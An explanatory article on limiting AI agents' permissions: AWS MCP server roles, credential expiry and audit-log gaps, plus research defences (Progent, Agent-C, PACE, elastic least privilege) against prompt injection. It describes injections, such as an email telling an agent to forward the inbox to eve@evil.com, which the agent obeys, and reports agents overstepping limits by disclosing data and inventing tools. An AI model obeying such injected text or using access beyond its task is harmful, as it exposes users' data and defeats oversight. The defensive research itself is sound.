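AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission they give it. This is a good argument against letting an agent share a developer's role. Developers often have broad permissions because their employer trusts them to recognise a production database, and an agent using the same role gets those permissions without that judgment. A boundary on the shared role would limit the developer as much as the agent.

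AWS therefore recommends creating narrower roles just for agents. The developer names the role in the MCP client's configuration file, which means the developer can also name an administrator's role there. AWS suggests tagging the agent roles, for instance with *Usage* set to "Agent", and using an SCP to enforce the choice. Such an SCP could contain this statement:

```
{
  "Sid": "OnlyAgentRolesThroughMCP",
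  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/Usage": "Agent" }
  }
}
```

The denial applies only when both conditions hold. If a developer connects an agent with an administrator's role that has no *Usage* tag, AWS treats the missing tag as different from "Agent" and rejects the agent's requests. This treatment of missing keys caused the problem in the EKS example, but it is useful here. The developer can still use the administrator's role directly, since those requests don't have the mark.

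The proxy program partly undoes this separation when a user configures several credential profiles. It adds an optional parameter named *aws_profile* to the schemas of *call_aws* and *run_script*, which lets the agent choose the identity behind each request. If the agent picks the production profile for a staging task, the request is still well-typed, and AWS will evaluate it with production permissions. The list of profiles should therefore contain only roles that the agent may use for any of its tasks.

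### Credentials that expire

AWS recommends that users of its MCP server log in with `aws login`, which replaces their credentials every 15 minutes and keeps the session going for up to 12 hours. A copy of the credentials left in a file, as Crane's Railway token was, soon stops working. But an agent using the live session gets each new set, so it keeps its access until the session ends.

AWS has also added an OAuth-based browser login, which gives the agent no additional permissions, according to AWS's sign-in guide for the server. The agent receives an access token that lasts up to an hour and a refresh token that it can exchange once for a new pair. If the user revokes the refresh token, the agent can't get more access tokens, but its current one may work for up to another hour. To block the agent immediately, an administrator has to add a policy that denies requests from that login session,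 which AWS identifies with the key `aws:SignInSessionArn`.

According to the guide, root users need no extra permissions to connect an agent this way. An account owner logged in as root could apparently give an agent full access to the account just by approving the request in the browser.

### What the logs record

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, can record an agent's action twice. One entry is for the call to the MCP server and includes the tool's name, the identity that made the call and an exact copy of the arguments. The other is for the resulting request to the AWS service. In AWS's example of this second entry, a developer's role reads a file from a storage bucket, and the *invokedBy* field contains "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com". Without that field, the entry would look much like the developer's own activity. Giving the agent a separate role makes its requests easier to tell apart from the developer's,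 including requests that don't go through the server.

CloudTrail records the second entry only if the customer has turned on data-event logging, because AWS classifies the requests that its MCP servers forward as data events rather than management events. AWS promises "a complete record" in its launch post but doesn't mention this setting. If a company logs only management events, an agent could delete a volume without the request appearing in the company's log, and an existing alarm on deletions might not go off.

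AWS also publishes counts of calls and errors for each of the server's tools in CloudWatch, its monitoring service. AWS notes that a sudden rise in user errors often means that an agent lacks a permission or is passing wrong parameters, so the counts could reveal an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden deletion. A successful deletion wouldn't stand out, because listing volumes and deleting them both count as successful uses of *call_aws*. An alarm based on the CloudTrail entries can distinguish the two, but it alerts somebody only after the volume has been deleted. That may still be early enough to revoke the agent's access before it deletes another.

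## Progent: permissions narrowed to the task

A separate AWS role keeps an agent from using a developer's permissions, but the role must still cover every task the agent may receive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same problem on GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. An agent that connects to GitHub's MCP server with an older kind of token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. A token limited to those two would be safer, but it would fail if the next request were to fix a broken build.

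The agent could ask the user for each extra permission, but users tend to say yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) propose giving the agent a new policy for each task. Progent intercepts every tool call the agent makes and checks it against the current policy. People can write the rules, or a language model can derive them from the user's request and revise them during the task.

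### One policy and its updates

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice listed in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Nobody knows yet what the email contains, so the first policy lets the agent search for it and do nothing else. The email turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The policy then changes as the agent learns more:

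| What the agent has just read | What the policy model changes | Kind of update |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list | Adds reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Limits Slack messages to that recipient | Narrowing |
| The 20 most recent emails | Nothing | None |

In simplified notation, the policy now reads:

```
allow search_emails  when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
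                      and subject == "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails    when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent obeys and calls *send_email*. No rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error that reminds the agent of the original task. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted. As in Cedar, a forbid rule overrides any allow rule, and Progent denies any call that no rule allows.

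Progent stores these rules in JSON Schema, the language MCP uses to describe tool inputs. The Slack tool's schema accepts any string as the recipient, while the policy accepts only "alice". A Progent policy is therefore much like a second, stricter schema that lasts for one task.

### Which updates need approval?

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. A solver checks each tool for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't, much as AWS's analysis does for an edited Cedar policy. If there is no such call, Progent applies the update automatically. An expansion needs a person's approval unless a setting accepts or refuses such requests automatically. In experiments on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used for TACIT, only 6% of updates were expansions.

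Between approvals, then, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the policy. If that model had proposed adding *send_email* after reading the poisoned message, the solver would have detected that the update allowed a new call, and Progent would have held the update for approval.

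Progent also reduces how often the policy model reads untrusted text. The model first decides, without seeing a call's result, whether the call could require a policy update. It reads the result only if so.

### What can a model-written policy guarantee?

Monotonic confinement compares each policy with the one before it, so it can't show that the first policy was narrow enough. For example, the developer who wanted to clear out the storage left over from a load test didn't name a volume, and a policy model could reasonably start with either of two policies.

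The initial policy could allow the agent only to list volumes. After reading the list, the model would propose permission to delete vol-0a11. This is an expansion, so someone would see the identifier and could check it. Alternatively, the initial policy could allow the agent to delete any volume, since the request is about deleting things. After reading the list, the model would narrow this permission to one volume, and Progent would apply the change without asking anyone. If the model had picked vol-0b22 by mistake, the agent could delete the customer records. The solver would still be right to classify the change as a narrowing, because the new policy allows nothing that the initial one didn't.

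Administrators can guard against this with fixed rules, which Progent evaluates before the task's policy. No task policy can allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. But like Cedar at the gateway, Progent's rules can't look up a volume's tag, so the administrator would have to list the production volumes by identifier or rely on AWS's own policies to protect them.

Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In the email example, an attacker could inject an instruction to put a malicious link in the agent's summary for Alice's colleague or the user. The policy would still allow the message if the recipient was "alice".

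The guarantee also depends on where Progent runs. Users can add it to an existing product by routing the agent's MCP and model connections through a proxy, but the proxy doesn't control tools built into the agent. In a coding agent, these usually include the command line. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### Model-written and hand-written policies compared

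Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten simulated agent scenarios. In the main runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as both the agent and the policy model, and a setting approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Policy | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Written by the model, never updated | 2.5% | not reported |
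| Written by the model, every update approved | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Written by the model, reviewed by a person | 0% | not reported |
| Written by hand | not reported | 0% |

According to the paper, the agent with Progent completed tasks about as often as the undefended agent on both benchmarks. With an older defence, which removes whole tools before the task begins and ignores their arguments, the agent completed fewer AgentDojo tasks and more attacks succeeded than with Progent.

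Because the main runs approved every expansion, monotonic confinement stopped no attacks in them. The 1.0% and 3.9% measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker controlled. Refusing every expansion produced the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings.

The two zeros need some caution. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past the model's policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. People writing rules by hand could add knowledge of which tools to trust. On AgentDojo, the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would always reject a malicious address. Such a reviewer would be much more careful than the users who approved 93% of their prompts. The researchers also left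 out two AgentDojo attacks that promote a different but legitimate hotel, the kind of attack that succeeded once against TACIT.

The result also holds with models other than GPT-4o. Every policy model the researchers tried kept the attack success rate below 5%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Injections aimed at the policy model, such as a request to allow all tools, raised attack success only slightly.

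A later test by the developers of a competing system was much less favorable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran Progent with newer models on two other benchmarks. For each model, they reported the type of attack that succeeded most often:

| Attack success | Undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| MCPTox, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 8.8% |
| MCPTox, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 20.4% |
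| MCPTox, GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.9% | 46.4% |
| PASB, Qwen-3.8-27B | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| PASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| PASB, GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.5% | 62.5% |

On MCPTox, Progent also raised the Qwen agent's refusal rate from 0.2% to 45.9%. MCPTox puts malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Progent's policy model reads those descriptions when it writes the first policy, and Shi and colleagues assume that everything it reads at that stage is trustworthy. This probably explains some of the MCPTox results, since malicious tool descriptions can lead to a wrong policy even when the user's request is benign.

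### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so they can't be checked one call at a time. For example, a shop may let its agent read out a customer's order only after confirming who is asking. The lookup is the same call with the same arguments whether or not that check has happened. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules like this.

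In one of their test cases, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a model that judges whether actions follow a written policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming her identity. Agent-C's rule, in simplified notation, prevents that:

```
before get_order_details(order):
  require an earlier find_user_id_by_email(...) that returned a user
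  require owner(order) == that user
```

The agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A read-only function supplied by the tool's developers gets the order's owner from the shop's records. Such a function could also read a volume's environment tag. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data in the meantime, but a coworker can retag a cloud volume at any time.

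AWS's Dogwood can express similar rules at the AgentCore gateway. A useful one for cloud storage, written here in the same notation as an illustration, would require a backup copy before each deletion:

```
before delete_volume(volume):
  require an earlier create_snapshot(volume)
```

The rule requires a backup snapshot before every deletion, so it doesn't need to distinguish mistaken deletions from intended ones. Any snapshot from earlier in the session satisfies the rule, even if the data has changed since. Checking that the snapshot finished successfully would require a further condition.

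Agent-C applies a type check and then the policy while the model is still producing the call. The type check covers only basic types such as numbers and strings. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C checks each argument's type as the model writes it. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards it and has the model write another. Once the call is complete, a solver tests whether the session, including this call, can still comply with every rule. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities Agent-C needs, so with their models it has to request a whole new call.

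The researchers used τ-bench, an earlier relative of the benchmark in the TACIT experiments, with 115 tasks at a simulated retailer and 50 at a simulated airline:

| | Followed the rules, unguarded | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

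The perfect scores are expected, since Agent-C won't release a call that breaks an encoded rule. The task figures are more informative, because they show that strict rules didn't make the agents less useful. But even when following every rule, the agents failed the customer in at least a quarter of cases on average, only slightly less often than without the rules.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in over 20% of the retail tasks, and Agent-C prevented all of that harm. As with Progent's fixed rules, someone first had to translate the company's policy into formal rules, although the researchers report that current models can do this from English.

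### PACE: authority from the user's request alone

Progent lets a model propose new permissions after reading a tool's output. PACE instead uses ordinary code, not a language model, to derive permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so text from a web page or a tool description can't widen them. Just before a call runs, PACE freezes the call's arguments and lists its effects, including the operation, the resource it acts on and whether the change will persist. It then checks each effect against permissions limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time.

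A separate check traces where the call's arguments came from and blocks the call if untrusted data could lead to an unsafe effect. In a test on a subset of tasks with Qwen, this check alone reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, which makes it nearly unusable on its own. Checking effects alone stopped the same attacks and left 64.6% of tasks completed. Li and colleagues attribute most of PACE's security gains to the effect check.

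They tested PACE on eight benchmarks with the three models in the table above. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons between defences and tied for lowest in 14. Each comparison covered one type of attack and one model. Task success on the full benchmarks fell by at most 2.92 percentage points. An automated search for new attacks, run on one model, succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

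The researchers tested a weaker version than the one for which they prove their full guarantees. The tested version can restore a call that the tracing check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can repair a call without checking the repaired version again. Without restoration, the tracing check would have made the agents much less useful.

PACE also needs a request specific enough to derive permissions from, such as "Delete vol-0a11". A request to do whatever Alice's email says specifies almost none of the permissions the agent will need, and Progent's updates are meant for such requests. The full benchmarks show only a small loss in task success, but an average over many requests can hide larger losses on the vague ones. On a smaller set of tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, PACE reduced task success from 66.7% to 33.3%.

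### Elastic least privilege: permissions with a running cost

Parkinson and colleagues want the agent to take permissions into account while it plans. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much it would use before choosing an action. It can return a permission early to use less of the budget. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it borrowed.

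The price per minute is

ρ = s × Σ hᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the power of each borrowed permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor hᵢ grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The main one is text from strangers, private data and a way to send data out or change something. An agent that has already had two of these can't get the third, even after it has returned the permissions that gave it the first two.

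In a simulated GitHub example, an agent fixing a build borrows read access first, adds write access six minutes later and returns both after another six. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset. In a second task, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gets read access to eight private repositories, but a ban on combining that access with permission to publish stops it from publishing anything.

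The paper has no experiments, and the researchers say that agents may ignore the prices. They cite a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. In theory, the model guarantees a limit on how much extra power an agent can hold for how long. This limit is little help against a deletion, which can take only seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

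Elastic least privilege has a practical advantage over Progent, Agent-C and PACE, which all inspect calls on their way to the tool. It limits the credential itself, so the service would also enforce the limit on a request made directly with curl. This works only if the agent can't reach any other credential, which the researchers call their most demanding assumption.

None of the four papers tested its method on a real cloud API. Progent and PACE ran on simulated benchmarks, Agent-C on a simulated shop and airline, and elastic least privilege only in the illustrative GitHub simulation. A cloud account would add thousands of operations, other people changing the same resources, and tools that accept whole programs as a single argument.

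### How existing agents enforce their limits

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined what published agents do now. They studied 40 popular open-source systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. Around these calls they counted 5,017 constraints:

| How the program enforces the constraint | Share | Example |
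|---|---|---|
| It checks in code | 70.5% | UFO checks that a reply has the declared structure |
| It only asks the model to comply | 21.9% | TradingAgents asks for at most eight market indicators |
| It leaves the model unable to violate the constraint | 7.6% | TradingAgents gives an analyst only four tools |

Checks in code are about nine times as common as limits on what the model can do. These limits are no more common where they matter most. They make up 6.7% of constraints when a model's reply decides what the program does next or runs as code, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

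To judge whether the constraints were adequate, the researchers had one AI agent work out what each call needed without seeing the code, and another extract what the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results. Where a call needed a limit on the model's abilities, the program had one in only 25% of cases, and in another 40% it had a check in code instead.

82% of the calls had checks both before and after the model's reply, but only 5.3% met all their requirements. This standard is strict, because a call fails if it misses a single requirement, and it rests partly on the researchers' judgment. Calls usually failed because programs checked the form of a reply more thoroughly than whether it made sense to act on it, a problem also seen with typed interfaces.

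Some programs had policy checks but did not always enforce them. Gemini CLI has an optional feature that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. In Skyvern, which automates web browsers, the policy engine correctly denied a click, but the code that performed the click never read the decision.

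Most of the gaps were harmless in practice, but the researchers found 60 distinct weaknesses that could let a bad reply cause damage, and triggered 38 of them. One needed no attacker. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool in all five runs even though its list of candidate tools was empty, because the model made up names that happened to exist in the full catalogue. For each of the 38, the researchers wrote a small patch that enforced the missing constraint in code. Every patch stopped the original exploit, and 23 left no working variant.
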